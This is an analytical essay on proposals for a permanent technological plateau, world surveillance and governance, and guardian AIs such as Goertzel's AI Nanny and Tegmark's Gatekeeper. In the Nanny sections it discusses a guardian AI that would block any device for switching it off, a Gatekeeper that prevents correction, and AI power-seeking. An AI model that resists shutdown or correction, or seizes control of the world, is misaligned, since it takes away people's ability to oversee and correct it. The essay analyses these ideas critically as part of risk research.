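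He thinks it implausible that technology will stay near its present level, because that would break several long trends. In 2007, he calculated that the world economy would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous half-century.

Technology might instead rise for a while and then level off, but something would have to stop it. Bostrom considers three explanations:

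- The laws of nature might forbid a posthuman condition. He sees no sign that they do.
- The necessary technologies might be too difficult. But a long series of feasible steps only takes time, so a real barrier would have to defeat trial and error, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
- Humanity might decide to stop and keep to a permanent ban, but enough people would first have to turn against innovation.

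The means of reaching and maintaining the decision must also leave the human condition intact. Bostrom points out that a worldwide system of mind control, or of surveillance used to steer human development, might change life so much that the result would be posthuman. The 1984 scenario has this problem.

A plateau also gets less likely the longer it has to last. If humanity has some chance in each period of becoming posthuman or going extinct, and this chance doesn't shrink fast enough, one or the other eventually happens. Bostrom makes the same argument against recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He considers a plateau somewhat more likely than recurrent collapse because a stable surveillance state could prevent major change, but such a state is hard to reconcile with the ordinary human life that H.F. and McKibben want to protect.

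H.F. wrote that a world without AGI, even one certain to collapse, would be preferable to a world in which AGI had more than a 5% chance of causing extinction, because humans have recovered from collapses before. Bostrom agrees that a collapse which humanity survives would probably not be permanent, but notes that every past collapse was local, so other advanced societies could carry on where the failed ones left off.

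One commenter asked H.F. how many nuclear wars humanity could survive if one came every 200 years. At that rate, there would be 50 in 10,000 years. If each had, for illustration, a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 36% chance of surviving them all. Every civilisation that recovered would also have to adopt the ban on AI again, perhaps without remembering why the previous one had adopted it.

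### Whether standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological development can make certain a catastrophe that growth might have avoided.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A world that keeps advancing passes through each level once and faces its risk only while it is there, but a world that stops faces the same risk every year, so its chance of survival falls toward zero. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

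This model doesn't explain why more advanced technology should ever be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model offers an explanation based on wealth, with these assumptions:

- Technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume.
- A planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky production.
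- The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β. The exponent β is larger than α, so society can reduce the risk by keeping consumption steady and using all further gains for safety.
- Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. A number called γ measures how quickly its value declines.

For example, suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they consume only as much as before, x falls to one half and the risk falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of its earlier level.

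While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curves economists use for inequality and pollution. The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise a catastrophe remains certain in the long run, even under the planner's best policy.

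In a simulation with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own destruction, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. With the same values, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, which means multiplying more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles.

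The argument against stopping changes if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that complete stagnation is then the safest path, because the world never makes the dangerous discoveries. Slowing down may not help, because a slower world still makes each discovery eventually. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they say that technological development can reduce risk if any risky technology already exists. Nuclear weapons already exist, so the choice is between a continuing risk from old technology and an added risk from new technology.

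If building AGI carried a one-time 5% risk of extinction, a plateau with a yearly risk of 0.1% would reach the same total risk in about 51 years, and one with a yearly risk of 0.01% would reach it in about 513 years. A permanent plateau would eventually be the more dangerous choice, but only if the world was much safer once it had survived the arrival of AGI. If AGI kept creating new dangers, this comparison would no longer favour building it.

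The model also treats technology as a single package. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that societies could support vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs, and that this may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all technology. They say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. Reversion would be stagnation in their sense, but a society could give up AGI, uploads and assemblers without stagnating if it kept improving other technologies, such as vaccines.

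They even give an example that supports the case for a plateau. If safety policies improve over time, whatever happens to technology, cumulative risk can stay finite under slow growth while fast growth makes catastrophe certain. By the same calculation, a world with frozen technology could survive. Its people might gradually dismantle their nuclear weapons, for instance, which would require better politics but no new inventions.

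Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that richer societies will spend enough on safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for tying risk to consumption when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands his criticism. It links risk to technology, but it still relies on a planner who weighs consumption against safety correctly. They accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

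### How many lives a plateau would give up

Many opponents of a plateau think that even if it lasted, it would waste most of what the future could contain. Newberry estimates that if humanity stays on Earth, the future holds at least 100 trillion lives, about a thousand times as many as have been lived so far. This estimate assumes about 11 billion lives per century for one million years.

If humanity settles the Solar System and fills it to capacity, Newberry's estimate rises to about 10^27 lives. Across all scenarios, including those with settlement of other galaxies and digital people, he expects 10^30. Most people in the larger scenarios would be digital. Even on extremely pessimistic assumptions about those scenarios, he expects around 10^28 lives.

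Bostrom's figures show more directly how much depends on digital lives. Newberry reports them as at least 10^35 biological lives that could exist over the whole future, or at least 10^58 lives if digital people are possible. These are estimates of what could happen, whereas Newberry's own are averages weighted by likelihood. Bostrom's figures also depend on rough assumptions, such as the one in *How big is the cosmic endowment* that one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years.

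The estimate for Earth also depends heavily on risk. The figure of one million years is based on natural dangers. If humanity also faced a constant 0.1% risk of destroying itself each year, it could expect to last only about 1,000 years, long enough for some 110 billion lives, about as many as have been lived so far.

Newberry replies that human-made dangers can at most reduce a million years to zero, whereas real safety could extend humanity's time on Earth to hundreds of millions of years. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a billion years would add a million years to the average. But this reply works for a plateau only if a world with roughly today's technology could become that safe.

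H.F. thought that there would still be a vast number of lives on Earth, and that they would be more valuable than a universe transformed for digital people. This raises the question of whether digital people count morally.

### Whether digital lives count

H.F. argued that a person has to be both sentient and biological, so an upload isn't one. In H.F.'s view, being human means being biological, mortal and bound to Earth, and turning humanity into software would destroy it. A commenter replied that only someone who gives digital lives no value, or far less than biological ones, could conclude that a permanent human world loses little.

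Bostrom's total with digital people is 10^23 times larger than his total without them. Even if a digital life were worth a billionth of a biological one, the digital lives would still add up to 10^14 times more than the biological ones. To keep them from dominating the sum, one has to value each at almost nothing or stop adding lives together.

Defining a person as biological doesn't justify giving digital lives no value. H.F. also gave weight to animals, and to aliens if any exist, so being human wasn't the test. If an upload could suffer and enjoy life as a person does, H.F. would have to explain why the material of its brain matters so much. The case for ignoring uploads would be much stronger if they had no experiences at all. Bostrom considers whether machines have experiences an important question for judging a future populated largely by them.

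Another doubt, raised by Kent (2017) in *Replication Ethics*, is whether running the same conscious life N times is worth N times as much as running it once, or only about the same. If identical lives count once, a digital population made up largely of copies would be worth far less than its size suggests. The doubt would not apply to digital people who lived different lives.

Even if digital people would matter morally once they existed, humans may have no duty to create them. In the forum discussion *Digital minds are most of what matters*, a commenter argued that people have traditionally cared about sentient beings who exist rather than those who might exist. If caring about digital minds meant giving them all of humanity's resources, people would probably weaken that norm or stop making such minds.

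### Whether more lives make a better world

H.F., who cared about the quality of lives and not their number, also argued that a larger population will suffer more in total, since every imperfect world contains suffering.

A commenter asked whether H.F. wanted to reduce total or average suffering. Total suffering might be lower in a world whose population stays small. But quality of life has risen along with population and life expectancy since the Industrial Revolution, so wanting to reduce average suffering is not an obvious reason to stop technological progress.

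The commenter then offered H.F. a choice between an eternal utopia, perfect except for one second of the mildest headache, and an empty universe. H.F. found the utopia more attractive but thought the moral reasoning favoured the empty universe. This answer undermines H.F.'s own proposal. If avoiding suffering matters above everything else, 10,000 years of ordinary human life are also worse than nothing, because they would contain far more pain than one headache. Yet H.F. called extinction uniquely tragic and wanted AI banned to prevent it.

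The person-affecting view offers a better defence of a plateau. On this view, the missing 10^30 lives are not a loss, though extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. But deaths from ageing that further research might have prevented still count against a plateau.

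## A world authority or a guardian machine

H.F. left open who would enforce a permanent ban. It could be a world authority strong enough to stop any government or small group that broke the rules, or a machine built for the purpose. An early argument for a world authority came from thinking about uploads and a danger that involves neither accidents nor weapons.

### What competition could do to uploads

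Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked where evolution might lead if no sudden catastrophe interrupted it. He gave two reasons to doubt that it will keep producing advances like consciousness, language and civilisation. First, past progress may have been luck. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any beings able to look back on their history would live on the other 0.1%, and all of them would see a record of success. Second, progress could end even if it was inevitable until now.

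In his first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later a language module, and finally an executive module to make its decisions, saving money at each step. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables for pleasure, gradually lose ground to more efficient competitors. The economy may end up full of specialised modules with no complete minds among them, and it could be rich and inventive even if nobody in it feels anything.

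Bostrom objects to this world because he fears nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. Unlike H.F., he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so his objection is not that machines have replaced biological people.

In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but the most competitive ones do only repetitive work. Friendship, games, art and love disappear because they take time and earn nothing.

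People today are under much less pressure of this kind, and Bostrom attributes this to a temporary mismatch. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, but few men want that. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, and a child takes years to grow up. As a result, the economy has long grown faster than the population, and average incomes have risen.

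Uploads could remove both of these brakes. A copy needs no childhood, and the uploads most willing to copy themselves would soon be the majority. New copies could appear within hours, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep up. Even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would not be enough, because the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, and repeated doubling eventually overtakes that growth. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to run, and an upload that spent anything on leisure would risk being replaced.

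Bostrom gives three reasons why play and art might not survive as ways to advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, this would be more reliable than a display and use fewer resources. Third, some displays have little value in themselves, such as macho posturing that ends in gang violence.

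### Why only a singleton could prevent it

Bostrom calls minds "eudaemonic agents" if they stay conscious and keep interests beyond work. He considers two ways to protect them, the first of which is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Careful checking could prevent copying errors, but new kinds of mind could also come from learning, enhancement or unexpected combinations of modules. Some people alive now would probably make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if doing so helped them spread. To prevent every such change, society might have to ban individual experimentation and social reform. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself, which gives him another reason to reject a plateau.

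The second way is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds, so that modules did the jobs where they helped most without driving everyone else out. Bostrom doubts that markets would do this on their own. Powerful competitors might steal from eudaemonic agents or rewrite the laws in their own favour. The agents' values might drift over the generations. Everyone might also want complete minds to exist in the distant future but leave someone else to pay for them.

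A single country could not keep up the policy for long. Suppose that protecting leisure cut its economic growth from 3% to 2% a year. A rival that started equally rich would be about 130 times richer after 500 years, and could take over the protected country or force it to abandon the policy. Governments would therefore face the same selection that the policy had prevented among individuals.

Only a singleton escapes this, because it has no outside competitors. Bostrom defines a singleton as a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world that can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it everywhere. It could leave most of daily life alone and allow experiments, intervening only when an experiment threatened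 its constitution.

He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition will destroy everything people value. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so the argument doesn't settle whether anyone should try to create a singleton now.

A successful ban on uploads and AGI would prevent both scenarios, since nothing else on the list of feared technologies can copy a worker in an hour. But a country that broke the ban could gain the same kind of growing advantage over the countries that kept it, so a ban that depends on each country's restraint is under constant pressure from whichever country is most tempted to break it.

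### The urn of inventions

Fifteen years later, Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considered world government as a defence against weapons and accidents. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they keep drawing and cannot put a ball back.

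Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it required only passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes and shot people who kept the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, since law and order might also have collapsed.

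The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

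- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

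Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be dangerous because a small minority of people would use them. Other black balls would tempt ordinary people or governments. If one side in the Cold War could have destroyed all the other's missiles by attacking first, fear alone might have started a war. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could have ruined it by heating their homes and driving to work. Bostrom also allows for bad luck, such as a physics experiment that everyone has judged safe but that sets off a process that destroys the planet.

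A race to build superintelligence could resemble the Cold War case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and letting a competitor win. Developers could launch unsafe systems even if everyone involved wanted a good outcome.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

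### Two responses he considers too weak

There are four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals so well that they can't carry out an attack, or govern states so well that they can't either.

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless, because invention would have to stop almost everywhere. If a halt did succeed, he would count the permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also make bomb material much easier to produce in secret. He also wants people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This principle, differential technological development, affects the order in which inventions arrive,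 so it can't provide lasting safety if attack is still easier than defence once both are fully developed.

Changing people's motives does little to protect against weapons that anyone can make. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons, would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 100,000 such people, and the number needed to bring down civilisation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and 100,000. Cutting the users to 50,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between 50,000 and 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about 0.3 of one of the five tenfold ranges, which gives a probability of about 6%.

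Gentler motives would help more with dangers that involve a few governments. Bostrom notes that a first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

### Surveillance and world governance

Bostrom concentrates on the two remaining responses. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people whom no punishment would deter. The police would have to stop them during their preparations, which would require the ability to watch everybody.

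Bostrom describes one version of this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides people's identities unless an investigation needs them, and other staff and software watch the officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output, and savings on ordinary crime might cover the expense.

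Even perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom points out that such policing might make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Preventing a first strike requires an institution that can make every state disarm and inspect them all as closely as necessary. The same institution would deal with countries that refused to watch their own citizens. If a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that declined surveillance to protect privacy would endanger everyone else, even if it was otherwise well governed.

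Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific threat before building any of this might leave too little time. Rival powers negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades and still kept thousands of them, whereas a blogger could publish simple instructions for a biological weapon within days of a laboratory's paper. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on for its own purposes. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve its use and by releasing only the information that a particular decision requires. It is much less certain that these safeguards would hold against a determined government, and Bostrom leaves that question open.

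The end state is quite different from H.F.'s. Bostrom thinks that with both kinds of control in place, science and technology could safely continue even if the urn contains black balls. The authority would step in only when an invention threatened everyone. But he sets no condition for ending the authority. Someone may invent a defence against a particular danger, but the next invention could always be another black ball.

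The easier AGI is to build, the more of the system a ban on it would need. While the most advanced AI still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a ban mainly has to restrain a few companies and governments, and doesn't require everyone to wear a camera day and night. If people could one day train AGI on a home computer, it would be more like the bomb made from glass and metal.

Bostrom makes no overall recommendation. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government until near the end, explaining that readers already know them well. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of them, and that its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is.

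### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, proposed a guardian machine in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would delay the Singularity, the point at which rapidly improving machine intelligence would transform the world in ways people could not predict. He found the idea irritating because he hates bosses and wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, but he compared the guardian to government, which he also disliked and thought necessary.

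His argument has five premises. People can't halt the advance of technology. That advance lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less money and skill. Humans will find it increasingly hard to monitor everything that happens. A limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably produced a good future. And a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. He called the last premise a value judgement and the others likely but uncertain.

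Because of the first premise, he disagreed with Joy and McKibben, who in his view had no practical way to make rival powers give up technology together. He also doubted Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because he thought regulators were too slow to enforce it without a machine's help.

The guardian would need:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to surveillance systems throughout the world, online and in physical space
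- control of a very large force of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them.

The programmers would write these goals in advance:

- avoid changing its own goals, and avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly
- give up control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
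- help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary necessities such as food and housing
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- take seriously any suggestion from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called the machine only mildly superhuman, but he suggested that it might exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed apes, which seems a large gap. A gap that size would help the machine recognise dangerous research, but would also make its reasoning very hard for people to check.

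During those 200 years, researchers would study how to create a superintelligence that reflected human values. Goertzel said he had no idea what would happen afterwards, but he wanted people to be able to live on as humans, merge with far more powerful AI minds, or do both through copies of themselves. He thought two centuries of research would give everyone a much better idea of what was possible. If nobody had solved the problem by then, people could launch the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better test for when it should give up control.

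The handover rule sets a latest date but no standard of safety that the successor must meet. If the 200 years ran out before anyone had built a trustworthy successor, the goal as written would require the Nanny to hand the world to an untrustworthy one, unless someone had arranged the renewal in time. Goertzel was also unclear about whether the handover could happen earlier. The goal's wording is "within 200 years", but when he considered the case where researchers succeeded after 20, he accepted that everyone would have to wait another 180. He did not think this mattered much, because people would be living comfortably without dying of disease.

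His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), is broader. It allows for a guardian that prevents the Singularity forever as well as one that only delays it, and includes nanotechnology and synthetic biology among the dangers the guardian would protect against. The permanent version would have no exit condition, and it seems to conflict with the essay's premise that a very long restriction is undesirable.

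### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

The Gatekeeper, one of the twelve scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, closely resembles the permanent version. In it, a superintelligence has the single goal of preventing anyone from building another, and it interferes with human life as little as that goal allows. According to Conn's summary, people live alongside helpful robots a little less intelligent than themselves, and some people have machine parts, but technological progress stays limited forever.

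| | AI Nanny | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Above human level, with self-improvement held back | Superintelligent |
| Task | Block dangerous technologies and help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Block any rival superintelligence and otherwise interfere as little as possible |
| End of its rule | Within 200 years, though people might renew it | None |

The Gatekeeper's task is simpler than the Nanny's, so there are fewer ways to misunderstand it. But a Gatekeeper that did only this task would not protect people from engineered germs, nuclear war or assemblers, so humanity could still destroy itself. Its makers would also have to start with a superintelligence whose goal stays fixed, which the Nanny is supposed to give humanity 200 years to learn how to build. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the Gatekeeper would prevent anyone from building another machine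 that could correct it.

### Whether a safe Nanny is any easier to build

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), disputed that a Nanny would be easier to build than a fully "friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. They argued that its programmers would have to solve most, if not all, of the same problems. If so, a Nanny couldn't give humanity time to solve those problems, because nobody could safely switch it on until most of them were solved.

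Goertzel had already considered a stronger form of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly superintelligence, and found it wholly implausible. A system that keeps redesigning itself has to preserve its goals through every redesign, and its makers have to predict something far more intelligent than they are, whereas the Nanny would stay at roughly the same level of intelligence. He also saw no reason for it to grow selfish or greedy, because a desire for power is part of human psychology and not of intelligence in general. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors.

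Holding back self-improvement answers only part of the objection, because the programmers still have to state the goals correctly and check that the finished machine has them. A machine with the Nanny's powers could do great harm without being selfish. For instance, it might forbid mountaineering if it took the instruction to end involuntary death too literally. Goertzel conceded that the machine might misinterpret this instruction and that nobody could specify the goals perfectly, and he relied on its openness to correction.

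Two of Goertzel's goals also conflict. The Nanny must listen to people who think it has made a mistake, but it must also prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its work, which would include a device for switching it off. Goertzel imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it would be too late to undo, and his whole reply was "Oops." He did say that people should get to know the machine before giving it much power, which would catch some errors. But a small-scale test can't show how a machine will behave once it controls the world's robots.

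He thought these difficulties would be worse in a machine that closely copied the brain if its designers understood little of what went on inside it. He expected AGI to come instead from systems with explicitly written goals. The leading AI systems of 2026 are more like the harder case. They are large neural networks that acquire most of their behaviour through training, and their developers only partly understand how they work internally.

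Building a Nanny would not avoid the political problem either. Goertzel accepted that somebody would have to impose it on the world without permission, or else the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He also took seriously the risk that its makers might add a secret password to control it. As safeguards, he suggested an open, international and democratic project, and added that others would have a strong motive to capture and torture any developer suspected of knowing the password. The second deterrent offers little comfort, since it assumes a struggle over who controls the machine.

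### Rule that lasts too long, or not long enough

Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good (totalitarian lock-in), because the government could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. In the past, people under a bad government could see or hear about better ones elsewhere, and some could escape to them.

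The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states weakened partly because reformers took over when a leader died, and partly because their people and rulers could compare them with richer and freer countries. A world state would remove the comparison, and longer-lived dictators or better ways to detect disloyalty could remove the problem of succession. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries never fell and at 25% if it fell to one.

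These are one person's guesses, and the gap between the last two doesn't measure the effect of founding a democratic world government, since a single country could also result from a tyranny conquering the rest. But if a world authority did raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 25 percentage points, and permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 25 points to be worth having.

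Robin Hanson has worried that a world government could decay. Large organisations, like old computer programs, tend to become rigid as people keep adding to them, and in a competitive world younger rivals eventually replace them. A world government would have no rivals, so its decline could bring down all of civilisation. Bostrom mentions a milder version of the problem, in which a world bureaucracy grows sluggish and drifts from the public interest.

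Both failures matter for a ban on AGI. A tyranny might keep the ban in force long after it stopped being useful, only because the ban justified its surveillance. A decaying authority might let inspections lapse while still preventing anyone else from organising better ones. The Nanny's fixed term and resistance to changing its goals are meant to prevent both failures, but they can do so only if the Nanny works as designed.

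### Whether a long AI ban needs a police state

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI, Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the world would probably never establish a global pause that did what its supporters wanted. If it did, she thought, the enforcement machinery would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. The first objection partly weakens the second, because governments that would rather let a pause collapse than accept a world police force are unlikely to end up with one.

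The fear of a police state rests on incentives and falling costs. Countries already compete to offer foreign companies low taxes, although they would collect more revenue if they all held firm. AGI might be worth far more to a country than being a tax haven. Recent treaty proposals rely on inspectors watching chip factories and data centres, which is possible at present. But if controls on chips made computation ten times more expensive, and its price otherwise kept halving every two and a half years, the price would be back where it started in a little over eight years. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and a few people with modest equipment can discover them, so to stop this kind of progress a government would have to control what researchers write and share. There may also be no natural lower limit to the cost, since the human brain manages general intelligence on less power than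 an old-fashioned light bulb.

Opponents of this argument point to technologies that ordinary law has held back. For more than thirty years after 1978, no company in the United States began building a nuclear power station, largely because regulation had made construction too expensive. This didn't require a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Most countries also have no cloned people or gene-edited babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who had created gene-edited babies. The trends in computing might slow down too, because they depend on investment. If governments banned the most profitable use of advanced chips, money and talented people would leave for other industries.

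The nuclear example is better evidence that a ban could last decades than that it could last centuries. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the country that stopped building reactors lost only some cheap electricity, and others kept building them. A ban on AGI fails if even one country breaks it and builds AGI. It isn't clear that a police state would maintain a ban longer than ordinary law would, since both need each new generation of officials to believe in the rules. The Soviet Union had an enormous secret police and still lasted less than seventy years. A future police state might last longer if, as Caplan feared, it had better ways of detecting disloyalty.

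Some supporters of restriction share the fear of tyranny. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists authoritarian lock-in among the catastrophic risks of the present course of AI development, along with loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. With or without a ban, a government with very capable AI could use it to watch and control its population. Belrose's objection therefore succeeds only if a ban would increase the risk of tyranny by enough to outweigh the other dangers that the ban would prevent.

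*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* holds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, even at some loss to people alive now. It questions whether restraint between countries is feasible, and whether the feasible forms would be desirable. The answers are likely to change during a long ban. At first, inspectors might need to visit only a few hundred large buildings. If the cost of training AGI kept falling, they would have to inspect smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

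## The Long Reflection

Bostrom's world authority would have no end date, and Goertzel's Nanny would give up power after a fixed number of years. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill instead propose that humanity hold off on irreversible steps until it has worked out what kind of future is worth having, a period they call the Long Reflection.

Anyone who wants a long moratorium has to say what the extra time is for, and the long reflection is the best-known answer. It was not designed as a ban on AGI, nanotechnology or uploading, however. MacAskill expects people to have far more powerful technology by the time it happens, including advanced AI.

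### The three stages

Ord set out the plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and discussed it in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He asks what everyone who has ever lived or will live would do if they could act together as one agent. His answer has three stages:

1. Reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.
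2. Spend a long period working out what the best use of humanity's potential would be.
3. Act on the answer at scale.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He therefore thinks people alive now should take on the first stage and leave most of the second to later generations.

Existential security doesn't require zero risk, but as on a plateau, the risk has to keep falling for safety to last. In Ord's example, it starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, which gives humanity just over a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks a steady fall may be easier than it sounds, because a good institution founded now also protects later centuries, and because people may eventually run out of dangerous things to invent. Bostrom's urn model of invention doesn't guarantee that they will run out.

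The case for the second stage rests on the risk of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and that they should try to find these mistakes before spreading them to other stars.

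### How long it would last

Proposed lengths for the long reflection vary enormously. Most come from the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, MacAskill's interviews, and his book *What We Owe the Future*.

| Who proposed it | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, in two interviews | 2018 | 10,000 years in one, perhaps a million in the other |
| Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong | 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
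| Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute | 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord | 2020 | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill, in his book | 2022 | Many centuries |

MacAskill defends the longer figures by comparing them with the billions of years humanity might last. He likens the Reflection to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought correspond to about seven hours of an 80-year life, and a million years to about a month.

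No individual would experience it that way, however. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (August 2020), Stocker pointed out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and asked why all of them would make sacrifices for people further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. The strength of this objection depends on how much they would have to give up.

### What must wait and what may continue

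Under Ord's plan, an action has to wait if it could plausibly fix a large part of the long-term future and people aren't yet confident that it is right. The main examples are:

- settling other stars and galaxies
- redesigning human biology, or letting people adopt radically new biological forms
- fixing one set of values permanently in institutions or machines.

Mass uploading would probably have to wait too, since it would change human life at least as much as new biological forms would. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless for people to order reliably obedient AI systems to find out what is right and do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have true answers. He would prefer that AI systems supply arguments while people make the judgements, or that people hand decisions over to machines very gradually.

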